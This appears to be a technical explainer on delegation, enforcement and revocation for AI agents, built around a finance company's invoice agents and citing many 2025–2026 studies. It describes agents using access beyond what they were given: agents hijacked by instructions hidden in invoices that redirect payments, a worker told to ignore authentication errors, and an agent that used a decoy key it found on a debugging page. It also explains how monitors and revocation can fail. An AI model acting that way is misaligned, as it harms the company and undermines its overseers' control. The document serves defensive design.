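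A full chain also shows the second company who the finance director is and which agents the first company runs. Prasad and colleagues let a company disclose the entire path, a selected part of it or only the current agent. But a service that sees only Reader cannot apply a rule such as "accept requests that began with Payments but not with Audit".

### Keeping the user, the agent and the delegation apart

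Many of these drafts extend an idea that South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out before most of them existed. When an agent uses its owner's login, one credential stands for the person, the program and the permission. South and colleagues propose a separate token for each:

- The user's ID token identifies the director. It comes from an OpenID provider, a login service of the kind that already lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.
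- The agent-ID token identifies Payments and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token authorises Payments to act for the director. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the scope and an expiry time, and the director signs it.

The director logs in to the provider, registers Payments there, and then issues the delegation token. A bank can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for the director, and that the director permitted this type of payment. If a thief attaches the delegation token to another agent, the hash of the agent-ID token no longer matches.

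South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to sign in separately to many services, and that the provider could track which services each agent uses. They suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative that relies less on one provider, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID systems already have, such as renewal and revocation.

Kasselman and colleagues also separate the director from the agent, but identify both in one ordinary OAuth access token, with the director in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. The director approves the request in a browser and the server signs the token, so the director does not need a signing key.

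The larger change is in how limits are set and enforced when one agent delegates to another. In the 2025 framework, a project agent sends an accounting agent a request and a plain-language description of the limits it must follow. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the project agent approves it. In Asor's and Niyikiza's designs, the sending agent writes the limits into a signed token, and a service outside both agents enforces them.

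### From a task to a scope

The director might give the original instruction in ordinary language, such as "Pay the March supplier invoices and get the foreign ones translated." A person or program must then turn this into a list of operations, such as `invoices.read`, and documents. Kasselman and colleagues place this step outside the scope of their draft.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limiting the resources it can use, such as a folder or a database. They recommend resource limits as the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce them even when an attacker has hijacked the model. In their proposed workflow, the user describes the limits in plain language, a language model converts them into formal rules, and the user corrects and approves the result. They leave testing this conversion to future work.

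Suppose the model converts the director's instruction into `invoices.*`. Under Asor's rules, the asterisk covers every operation whose name begins with `invoices.`, including `invoices.read` and, if the store offers it, `invoices.bank-details.update`. The director sees the word "invoices" and approves. Payments copies the scope into Reader's token, which is allowed because the two scopes cover the same operations. Reader then follows a hidden instruction in an invoice to change the supplier's bank account. The store makes the change because every signature is valid and each scope is within the one before. If the store added an `invoices.delete` operation a week later, the old token would cover that too.

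The director's review is supposed to catch the error, but South and colleagues warn that people miss mistakes in long policies, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to influence the conversion. Terms such as "sensitive data" can also mean different things in different settings. Asking the director to approve each unusual action would allow a narrower scope at the start, but people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading them. Kasselman and colleagues add that the authorization server has to record the approval and issue a grant for it, so a click on "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough.

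The problem gets worse with each hop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrating agent summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent only part of the description. By the time the job reaches Translator, "get the foreign ones translated" may have become "process the attached invoices", which gives Translator no reason to refuse a request for a French supplier's bank details. *SentinelAgent* (2026) puts the stated purpose in each token beside the permitted actions, as text and as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This preserves information that a list of permitted actions alone would lose, but software still has to judge whether an action fits the purpose, which is less certain than checking whether two numbers, such as 312 and 311, are equal.

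For Translator, the company can avoid most of the difficulty by having ordinary code create the token. When Reader's model proposes a translation, the code can let Translator read only that invoice for ten minutes, without letting the model choose the scope. This works because every translation needs the same permission. Payments' job varies more, and its scope depends on how well the director's sentence describes the payments the company wants to make.

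## Refusing unknown and revoked agents at execution

A limit on what Payments may do has no effect until something checks each action against it. Security engineers call this component an enforcement point. It is ordinary software that sits between the agents and a tool, such as the company's invoice store, and passes on or refuses each request.

### Five steps and four requests

For every request, the enforcement point in front of the invoice store takes these steps:

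1. Verify the signature and the key. A trusted issuer must have signed the agent's credential, and the sender must have signed this request with the matching private key. For OAuth tokens, the IETF's *RFC 9449* defines one way to prove possession of the key.
2. Look up the registration. The registry must have an entry for the agent's identifier, with an owner and an expiry date that has not passed.
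3. Check revocation. Nobody may have withdrawn the credential, the registration or any delegation in the chain. As Richer (2015), in *RFC 7662 OAuth Introspection*, sets out, a service can ask an OAuth server whether a token is still active.
4. Check the delegation chain and scope. Every delegation must lead back to the finance director without widening, and the last one must cover this operation on this invoice.
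5. Decide and record. The enforcement point allows the request only if every check succeeded. It refuses if a check failed or could not finish, and it logs the decision either way.

Suppose four requests arrive on 12 March. At 10:00, Reader asks for invoice 311 under its delegation from Payments. Next, an unregistered agent that a developer started on a company server asks for the same invoice. At 11:05, Reader asks for invoice 312, five minutes after the security team revoked its registration. Finally, a thief sends a request from another computer, using tokens of Reader's that they copied from a log file before the revocation.

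| Step | Reader at 10:00 | Unregistered agent | Reader at 11:05 | Thief with Reader's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and key | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail, no private key |
| Registration | Pass | Fail, no entry | Pass | Not reached |
| Revocation | Pass | Not reached | Fail, registration revoked | Not reached |
| Chain and scope | Pass | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Decision | Allow and record | Refuse and record | Refuse and record | Refuse and record |

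The unregistered agent passes the first step because the company's issuer gave it a genuine credential. Reader's credential is still valid at 11:05, so a system that checked only signatures would admit both agents. If Reader used bearer tokens, the thief would also pass the first step, and only the revocation would stop the request.

The order of the checks does not affect any of these decisions, but checking the signature first stops strangers from flooding the registry with lookups and keeps the log from recording the thief's attempt as something Reader did. The enforcement point also has to tell the agent when it refuses an action. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, notes that the agent may otherwise continue as if the action had taken place.

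The procedure has to run just before the action, even if somebody approved the action earlier. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. In a replay of 42 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, a system that never rechecked approvals let 15 of 23 improper actions take effect, while one that rechecked them just before acting let one through. The system without rechecks could not have caught the changes, so the comparison measures the gap in these cases but not how well the rechecking system would perform against a competent alternative.

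If a bank doesn't reply to a payment order, ordinary software resends the order with the same serial number, so the bank can recognise the duplicate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent may make a new plan instead. It might split the payment in two or use a different tool, so the second attempt doesn't match the first. The enforcement point should therefore count the money as spent until the bank confirms what happened.

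### Keeping the decision outside the model

A developer could instead use Reader's instructions to tell the model to open only the invoices it needs, and the model would probably comply most of the time. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a prompt is not an enforcement point, because nobody can verify how a model will respond to every malicious input, and the model's compliance leaves no evidence that anyone checked a policy.

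Models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tested 27 models with malicious instructions that posed as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60 per cent of trials, and the 15 top-end models in 19 per cent. GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. A model that resists every attack in one test may still fail against others, so it makes sense to treat model refusals as a first filter that reduces the number of bad requests.

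The policy needs the same protection as the check. If Payments' model could add accounts to the list of approved payees, a hidden instruction could make it add the attacker's account and then pay that account. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly.

Many toolkits for building agents leave it to the developer to check each tool call against a policy. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none compares the values in each call, such as the account number, with a policy. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, a fixed model output contained a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's standard code made the change. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own enforcement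 point, refused the identical call because the account was not on the merchant's list.

Ordinary code can also be wrong. An early version of ScopeGate refused payments above a ceiling, but it let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than anything. The corrected version accepts only a finite amount between zero and the ceiling. Developers can find such a fault, fix it and test the fix much more easily than they can correct a model's judgement.

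### Every path to a tool

An enforcement point in front of the invoice store provides little protection if Reader can bypass it with the password to the database behind it. Security engineers call the requirement to check every access complete mediation.

Checking every action is hard because agents often have several ways to do the same thing. A coding agent can change a file with a built-in editing tool, a shell command, a plugin or an outside server, and each route may pass through different checks. Yu (2026) describes Metis, which runs coding agents and sends their tool calls through a shared permission check. Yu tested one permitted and one forbidden change on each of five routes, and Metis made the right decision all ten times. The changes were never carried out, so the test does not show that every real change would pass through the check. Metis also relies on each tool to declare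 its effects correctly.

Yu also tested a helper agent started by a parent agent. With Metis's permission check and a shortened list of tools, the helper could see none of the five tools that might have let it escape its limits, and Metis blocked its forbidden action. When Yu removed both protections, all five tools were visible and the action went through. This was a single case, and it does not show which protection mattered.

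Reading an agent's source code may not reveal every route. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a company needs evidence of where its protected entry points are, and that inspecting code cannot identify every effect a machine might have.

### Agents without standing credentials

Another approach is to make the other routes useless. In the design that He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe (this is a different Yu), agents can propose changes to cloud systems but hold no standing credentials with which to make them. The cloud platform accepts changes only from the broker and from separate emergency accounts for people. Opening a port in a firewall would work like this:

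1. The agent proposes to open port 443 to a particular range of addresses.
2. A separate service compares the proposal with company policy and signs a certificate for exactly that change.
3. When the agent asks for the change, the broker verifies the certificate's signature and checks that the request matches it. It also checks the dates, the policy version and revocation, whether the target has changed since the approval, and whether anyone has used the certificate before.
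4. The broker confirms that something on the route can enforce every limit in the certificate. It then creates a temporary credential for this one change, makes the change and records the result.

If somebody has removed that part of the network since the approval, the broker refuses the request even though the certificate is genuine.

On live cloud services, He and Yu found that the broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of computers, and 137 milliseconds to firewall changes on Amazon's cloud. Most of the delay came from looking up the target's current state and creating the temporary credential. They also tested nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and the broker let no forbidden change through.

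These results hold only if the cloud platform rejects everyone else. One old password in an agent's configuration file would reopen a path around the broker. On Amazon's cloud, a temporary credential lasts at least 15 minutes, so the broker's proxy and the credential's narrow scope have to limit what a thief could do with it. He and Yu acknowledge that a broker outage stops every agent, and that the broker cannot tell whether an approved change was safe.

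### The evidence from *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi set the strict standard that an attacker who controls everything an agent's model writes should still be unable to exceed the authority the agent has received. They derive eight requirements from this standard and use them to audit four widely used ways of building agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. The table shows the ratings for the fourth, the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

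| Requirement | What it demands | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation record | Every delegation traces back to a person | Partly |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| Credentials tied to their holder | A stolen token is useless elsewhere | Partly |
| Short lifetimes | Credentials last no longer than necessary | Yes |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
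| Revocation | Withdrawals reach enforcement points promptly | Partly |
| Audit | A tamper-evident record links each action to its delegations | No |
| Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure makes every authorization decision | Partly |

The evidence for LangGraph comes from running a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model and checking whether its forbidden tool calls went through. The evidence for CrewAI and AutoGen comes from reading the code that runs tools, and the evidence for MCP comes from reading the specification dated 28 July 2026. The LangGraph result is the firmest, and Mellafe Zuvic reached the same conclusion independently. The MCP ratings are less certain because another table in the paper marks rotation and revocation as absent and audit as partial. The paper's audit covers only default settings, and none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization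 system.

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote their broker in about 160 lines of Python. It ties each token it issues to the receiving agent's workload identity and checks every tool call without consulting a model. They compared it with a simple system in which all agents shared one broad bearer token and the model decided what to do. The simple system failed against misuse of an agent's authority, token theft, attempts to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent, all of which the broker blocked.

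It also resisted 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction from a token or using a token whose parent had been revoked. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. Random guesses would almost never produce a valid signature under any sound design, so these rejections mostly rule out crude mistakes in the code that reads tokens.

An experiment measured the damage that one compromised sub-agent could do, using 2,000 generated delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared bearer token, the sub-agent could carry out all 8,100. With the broker, it could carry out an average of 1.5, exactly what its task required. That average depends on the generated tasks, and a real company might grant much more. The more useful finding is that the broker limited the sub-agent to the actions it was granted, so the possible damage would not grow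 with the company's systems.

Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. He and Yu's broker took more than 10,000 times as long, mainly because it contacted databases and cloud services. Checking a token therefore takes little time, and the delay comes from finding out whether the facts behind it are still true. Even 137 milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model often takes to respond.

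Another attack succeeded when the thief presented the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi don't treat this as a flaw, because their design assumes a thief can't present that identity. The broker is therefore only as secure as the check Reader passed to get its identity when it started.

Dantuluri and Sundi have not released the broker's code, and they have not tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks they audited. Their employer, VotalAI, sells a product built on the same principles.

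### When a check cannot finish

The third step needs an answer from a revocation service, which will sometimes be down. An enforcement point that fails closed refuses every request until the service returns. A service that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for 0.1 per cent of it, and 30 days contain 43,200 minutes, so the agents stop for about 43 minutes. If each decision also needs a registry and a log that are just as reliable, and the three fail independently, the total rises to about 130 minutes:

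(1 − 0.999³) × 43,200 ≈ 130

One service with 99.99 per cent availability, the level Microsoft promises for its login service on its *backup authentication system* page, would stop the agents for about four minutes a month. This average doesn't show when the outages happen, and 43 minutes of downtime matter less on a quiet Sunday than on the last day for paying suppliers.

Google had a much larger failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy update with blank fields crashed the system that checks requests to Google's cloud services. Engineers switched off the faulty part within 40 minutes, but one of the larger regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the failure also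 affected outside companies such as Spotify. Google said it would divide the system into separate parts that fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks.

Failing open makes sense for some checks. The faulty code at Google concerned quotas, and a customer who briefly exceeds a quota does limited harm. But if a revocation check fails open, an attacker who controls a revoked agent has a reason to knock the revocation service offline. Metis fails open in one setting, when a user has chosen to bypass permission prompts and the software that screens for risky calls breaks down. The call then goes ahead, although some fixed checks still apply.

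One compromise is to reuse the result of a recent check. He and Yu's broker keeps the last revocation status for five seconds and then fails closed, so it can keep working only through very brief interruptions. During an outage, Microsoft's backup login system can keep people signed in if they used the same application on the same device in the past three days. It reuses earlier policy results and cannot check for newly revoked certificates. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access* page, new sessions get no access, and administrators can turn off the reuse of old results, though this locks more people out.

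Suppose the security team revokes Reader and the revocation service goes down just afterward, while the enforcement point has an older answer that still shows Reader as active. The table compares the enforcement point's options.

| Rule during the outage | Agents in good standing | Revoked Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | All stop | Stops |
| Fail open | All continue | Continues until the service returns |
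| Reuse answers up to ten minutes old | Continue for up to ten minutes | Continues for up to ten minutes |
| Reuse answers for reading, fail closed for payments | Can read for up to ten minutes but not pay | Can read for up to ten minutes |

The last rule is probably the best for the director's company, because a late payment costs less than a stolen one. Bhadane and colleagues propose a general version in which an engineer marks each action as reversible, compensable (something can make up for it later) or irreversible. If the agent's reasoning looks doubtful, a reversible action may go ahead under observation, but an irreversible one waits for a person. The extra caution takes people's time. In the 42-case replay, the system that rechecked approvals sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the system that did not.

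Actions are easy to miscategorize. Nobody can take back an invoice's text once Reader has sent it to Translator, even though opening the invoice looks harmless. *Kairos* would deal with this by making changes in a temporary copy of the company's data and holding messages to outsiders until the checks finish.

### A hijacked agent with a valid identity

Suppose Reader is in good standing again, and an attacker hijacks it with an instruction hidden in invoice 311. Reader still has its own key, an active registry entry and a genuine delegation from Payments. The first three steps check only which agent is asking and whether it still has authority, so Reader passes them, and only the scope check can limit the damage.

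The delegation from Payments allows Reader to read invoices 305 to 315 until 17:00, but not to pay anyone. The enforcement point will therefore refuse if Reader tries to open invoice 320, read the payroll folder, make a payment or read any invoice after 17:00.

Reader can still open all 11 invoices in its range and send their contents to Translator, if Translator is an approved recipient. It can also put the attacker's bank account into its summary of invoice 311. Payments then proposes a payment to that account. This proposal is within Payments' scope, which covers invoices 300 to 399 and up to €50,000 per payment. If the attacker also hijacked Payments and the enforcement point allowed one payment per invoice, these limits would permit a loss of 100 × €50,000, or €5 million.

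Dantuluri and Sundi say their broker blocks this type of misuse, in which an agent uses its authority for an attacker. But the broker checks only tokens and their limits, so it can block the misuse only when the action falls outside the agent's grant.

A more specific limit would stop the payment to the attacker. The company could require each payment to go to the supplier's bank account on file, in a list that no agent can change. Mellafe Zuvic tested a rule of this kind, enforced by ScopeGate, with simulated payments. Three models each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every attempt. In another test, a model acting as the attacker was given the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. These results cover only one author's attacks, and Mellafe Zuvic describes the method as containment,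 not a cure.

Some attacks would still get past the list:

- Reader reports a €4,800 invoice as €48,000. The money goes to the supplier's real account, and the amount is below the limit.
- An attacker changes the list itself. *Agenra* (2026), another design for checking tool calls, notes that a monitor can follow its rule correctly and still use a wrong address from a compromised directory.
- The limit gets lost on the way to the tool. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user lets an agent email one summary to Alice, but the credential says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service would then accept a message to Bob.

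More rules can close some of these gaps. The enforcement point could compare each payment with the amount on the original purchase order, which Reader cannot edit. But *Kairos* points out that nobody can specify a user's intent completely in advance, so any monitor that can only allow or refuse will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. For example, when a supplier really changes banks, the enforcement point will refuse to pay the new account until somebody at the company calls the supplier on a known number and updates the list of bank accounts.

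## How quickly a revoked agent stops

Suppose an instruction hidden in an invoice hijacks Reader at 10:40, and the security team notices and revokes Reader's registration at 11:00. Reader does not stop at once. Four events follow, each at its own time:

1. Decision, 11:00:00. The security team marks Reader as revoked in the registry.
2. Arrival, 11:00:02. The enforcement point in front of the invoice store receives the news. Other enforcement points may receive it later, or never.
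3. First refusal, 11:00:07. The enforcement point has been reusing an answer from before the revocation, which it keeps for five seconds. It then refuses Reader's next request.
4. End of work under way, 11:25. Translator finishes a document that Reader sent at 10:58.

An administrator might call the revocation done at any of these times, but its effects are complete only at the last one.

### Spreading the news

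The simplest method is for the issuer to stop renewing Reader's credential, without sending a revocation notice. Reader then loses access when its current credential expires. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewals. With five-minute credentials, 1,000 agents need about three renewals a second, compared with one every 3.6 seconds if the credentials last an hour.

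With a revocation list, the issuer publishes which credentials it has withdrawn, and each enforcement point downloads the list at regular intervals. The W3C's Bitstring Status List uses one bit per credential, so a list for a million credentials takes about 125,000 bytes before compression.

An enforcement point can instead check the credential's status with the issuer on every request, as OAuth introspection allows. The status is then current, but 1,000 agents each making 20 calls a second would generate 20,000 queries a second.

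Pushed signals avoid most of that load because the issuer sends a message only when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how a login service delivers signed security events to the services that subscribe to them. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, such as "session revoked". Kasselman and colleagues' draft requires recipients to enforce such a change "without undue delay" but sets no time limit.

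South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem when agents delegate offline. The issuer doesn't know about the tokens that agents create this way, so it has to notify every service that might accept one.

When an enforcement point receives no signals, either there have been no revocations or the connection has failed. Heartbeats remove this ambiguity. A parent agent must keep issuing short signed messages, and its sub-agents lose access when the messages stop. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a design in which this loss of access takes up to 40 seconds at the recommended settings.

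| Method | Delay after the decision | Load | When the network is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Up to the credential's remaining life | One renewal per agent per lifetime | The revoked agent works until expiry, and then agents in good standing stop too |
| Revocation list | Up to the time between downloads | The whole list, for each enforcement point, at each download | The enforcement point uses an old list or refuses everyone |
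| Status query | Almost none | One query per request | The enforcement point refuses everyone or admits everyone |
| Pushed signal | Usually seconds | One message per enforcement point per revocation | The revoked agent continues, and the enforcement point does not know |
| Heartbeat | Up to about 40 seconds | One small message per sub-agent every ten seconds | Revoked agents stop on time, but others stop too if heartbeats cannot reach them |

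Combining ways of delivering a revocation helps when a fault blocks one of them. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) simulated ten revocation schemes on 1,000 enforcement points, with a fault that kept news of the revocation from a fifth of them. Push alone left that fifth uninformed. Only two approaches met all of the researchers' requirements. The first combined push with a repair process, in which enforcement points could also get the news from one another or from a shared log. Each enforcement point accepted an average of 0.9 calls from revoked agents and used 8 messages. In the second, enforcement points read a log every ten seconds, and each used 6 messages but accepted 51 calls.

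When the fault affected half of the enforcement points, push with repair exceeded the message limit. The heartbeat scheme failed partly because it left no record that a revocation had arrived. The comparison used simplified models of each method, so it may not hold for real products.

### The exposure window

The time during which a hijacked agent can do damage has three parts:

exposure = detection time + min(remaining credential life, delivery delay + cache time) + unfinished work

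The middle term is the smaller of two values because access ends either when the credential expires or when the enforcement point acts on the news, whichever comes first. If Reader makes 20 calls a second, the middle term alone allows this many calls:

| Method | Longest middle term | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential, no signal | 3,600 seconds | 72,000 |
| Five-minute credential, no signal | 300 seconds | 6,000 |
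| Two-second push, five-second cache | 7 seconds | 140 |

The first two rows assume that the issuer renewed the credential just before the revocation. If revocations come at random moments, the average is half the figure shown. The third row assumes that the signal arrives. If it does not, Reader keeps access until its credential expires, so five-minute credentials still help a company that relies on signals. Most of the seven seconds comes from the cache. If the enforcement point drops its saved answers when the signal arrives, as Kasselman and colleagues require, the number of calls falls from 140 to 40.

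Detecting a hijack sooner can matter more than the choice between expiry and the push. The security team took 20 minutes to notice this one, enough time for Reader to make 24,000 calls. Replacing five-minute expiry with the push would prevent at most 5,860 calls, while noticing the hijack ten minutes earlier would prevent 12,000.

Faster agents do more damage in the same time, so *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of calls. South also suggests this idea. An agent with a 50-call credential must return to the issuer for a new one after 50 calls, and the issuer will refuse if it has revoked the agent. The agent can therefore make at most 50 calls after the revocation, however fast it works.

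Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per time step. It made 6,000 unauthorised calls when its credential expired after 60 steps, 2,400 with periodic status checks, 500 with a push that took five steps, and 50 with the call limit. These numbers follow from the formulas, so the simulation mainly confirms the arithmetic. The call limit helps less when agents are slower. In a banking scenario with ten agents that acted about half the time, a push allowed an average of 15 unauthorised calls and a 60-call limit allowed 32.

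The limit applies to each credential separately, and an attacker can choose the most harmful calls. For the Payments agent, 50 payments of €50,000 would total €2.5 million.

### Heartbeats from a parent agent

Deochake's design deals with sub-agents that keep working after an operator has shut down their parent. Suppose Reader has split a long contract among ten helpers:

1. Reader creates a key and a credential for each helper. The credential contains a hash that ties the helper to Reader's heartbeat key, which Reader uses only for signing heartbeats.
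2. Every ten seconds, Reader signs a message with the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to the helpers.
3. When a helper makes a request, the enforcement point sends it a random number. The helper signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The enforcement point checks both signatures and the hash. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.

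The enforcement point needs only Reader's public heartbeat key and a clock, so it can enforce the revocation without contacting anyone. If the operator shuts Reader down, the longest time that a helper can keep authenticating, W_z, is limited by:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_max is the maximum heartbeat age allowed (30 seconds), Δh is the time between heartbeats (10 seconds), and ε is the maximum difference between the two clocks. Suppose Reader signs a heartbeat at 11:00:00 and the operator shuts Reader down a moment later. The enforcement point accepts that heartbeat during the current period and the next three, until 11:00:40. If its clock is one second slow, it accepts the heartbeat until 11:00:41.

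A helper that makes 20 calls a second could make 800 calls within the 40-second heartbeat limit, compared with 140 when the revocation push works, but the heartbeat limit still holds when the network fails.

The longest window that Deochake measured at these settings was 39.2 seconds. In another test, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini with a 20-second limit. After the operator killed the parent, five workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds, and the tokens still had most of the hour left. A worker given an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed.

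The paper's main claim is a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with a token's one-hour lifetime. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold.

Heartbeats add little traffic, about 17 kilobytes a second for 1,000 sub-agents. Lost heartbeats are a bigger problem because they stop legitimate agents. In a simulation where 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost, enforcement points wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests. If heartbeats stop arriving altogether, every sub-agent stops within about 40 seconds. An enforcement point whose clock is 30 seconds slow may accept an orphaned agent for 70 seconds, and one whose clock is fast may refuse legitimate agents.

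The method does not help if a thief copies the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can then sign new heartbeats. The operator would have to tell every enforcement point to reject the key, which again requires a working network. Revoking a single helper is also less certain than revoking all of them, because every helper receives the same heartbeat. Reader stops sending heartbeats to the revoked helper, but another helper could pass them on.

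### Acknowledged but not finished

A login service often does not contact every enforcement point itself, and may instead send the signal to a few receivers that forward it. Liu and colleagues divide the process into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the message; every gateway (an enforcement point in front of a tool) starts refusing calls; and the agent's effects stop.

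The researchers tested the gap between the middle stages on 16 cloud servers. Two receivers each forwarded revocations to four gateways, and the researchers blocked the second receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the login service recorded a successful delivery. Of the 225 test calls, 112 were assigned to the disconnected gateways, which accepted all of them, and each changed a file or a database. After the researchers restored the connection, no calls got through. The 112 depends on how they divided the calls, and the test does not show how often such faults happen.

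The researchers also tested a live agent on ten benchmark tasks and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent attempted 31 more calls across all the runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the fault blocked the revocation, the agent made 344 more calls, which led to 145 changes to files or data.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that marks a revocation complete only after every listed gateway has confirmed it, an observation period has ended, and no forbidden call has succeeded. They compared it with two other rules on eight cases, only one of which was a true completion. Relying on the receiver's stored copy gave seven false completions, relying on the gateways' confirmations gave five, and the monitor gave none. However, the monitor cannot detect calls through a gateway missing from its list.

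Work that an agent started earlier may continue even if every gateway refuses its new calls. Suppose the security team revokes the Payments agent, which has already queued two orders and scheduled a bank transfer for 17:00. Revoking its token will not stop the transfer if the bank does not check the agent's authority again before sending the money. Cancelling the task may not stop it either, because cancellation is only a request under both the Model Context Protocol and Agent-to-Agent.

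Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a procedure for finding and stopping such work:

1. A central record retires the original grant, so nobody can issue new authority under it.
2. Each provider, such as the bank, installs a fence. From then on it refuses any action under the retired grant that still needs a final decision, even if the agent scheduled the action earlier. It also lists the actions that it accepted before the fence.
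3. The systems match every message that one of them sent to another with a single outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise, an order in transit could be missing from both systems' lists.
4. A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the retired grant can no longer lead to a new action, "not quiescent" means that the verifier has found a way it still could, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing.

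A timeout never counts as success. The procedure also leaves alone any work that has separate, valid authority.

Zhu and Wang's prototype gave the expected result in all 17 test scenarios. Cancelling a task did not stop an action that the agent had already scheduled, and neither did retiring the grant without fences. With fences, the provider refused the action, even after a restart. The tests were simulations without a real bank or cloud service. If a real bank offered neither a fence nor any other proof that the order was closed, the verdict would stay indeterminate, and payments that the bank had already accepted would still go through.

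Stopping an agent's program can fail in similar ways. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) used small programs with no language model to test the stop functions of six toolkits for building agents.

| What the operator does | What can still happen | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a run | A tool finishes its action afterwards | All six toolkits, in at least one set-up |
| Sets a time limit | The action takes place after the deadline | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript, Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI |
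| Pauses for a person's approval | Another action in the same step goes ahead | All five toolkits that can pause before an action |
| Resumes after approval | An earlier action runs a second time | LangGraph in Python and JavaScript |

Cancellation often fails because the tool runs on a separate thread, which the toolkit cannot interrupt. OpenAI's Agents SDK will not apply its own time limit to such a tool, so at least some of these failures are avoidable.

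The small programs show what can happen but not how often. When real models chose the actions, an action went through during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, though Khan had written the tasks to make this possible. Khan proposes a separate gate that every action must pass through. The gate added about a millisecond per action and blocked all the failures in the table, provided that no action bypassed it.

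Revocation also cannot make an agent forget what it has read, as Parakhin points out.

### Revocation triggered by an alert

A company can shorten detection by revoking an agent automatically when an alert fires. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with decoys that no legitimate program should need to use, such as a fake login service and a fake access key.

In one test, a scripted attacker with a valid token logged in to a fake service. The service raised an alert, and a gateway revoked the attacker's access. The gateway refused the attacker's next attempt to export data within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the revocation. The test was run only once, so it does not show how much the delay varies.

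Revocation took longer when language models controlled the attackers, because the gateway had to wait for them to use the fake key. In one run, three of five attacking agents used the key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway gave it to them, and immediately lost access. The other two never used it.

The decoys prevented no more theft than ordinary security did. In a separate test of 60 sessions, a small model stole the data in all 20 sessions in which a web page revealed the real key. It failed in all 20 sessions after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 in which the page revealed a fake key instead. But the fake key also identified the attacker and led to its revocation in 19 of those last 20 sessions.

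In another run, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent by mistake. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debugging page, found the decoy key and used that instead. A person with a working key would have little reason to do this, and decoys depend on that assumption. Ghifiardi concludes that using a decoy is strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack.

### Wrongful revocation and reinstatement

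When hijacked agents are rare, even a fairly accurate alarm can lead to mostly mistaken revocations. Suppose a company has 1,000 legitimate agents and one hijacked agent, and its alarm always catches the hijacked agent but also flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. If the company revokes every agent the alarm flags, it will revoke 11 agents, ten of them by mistake.

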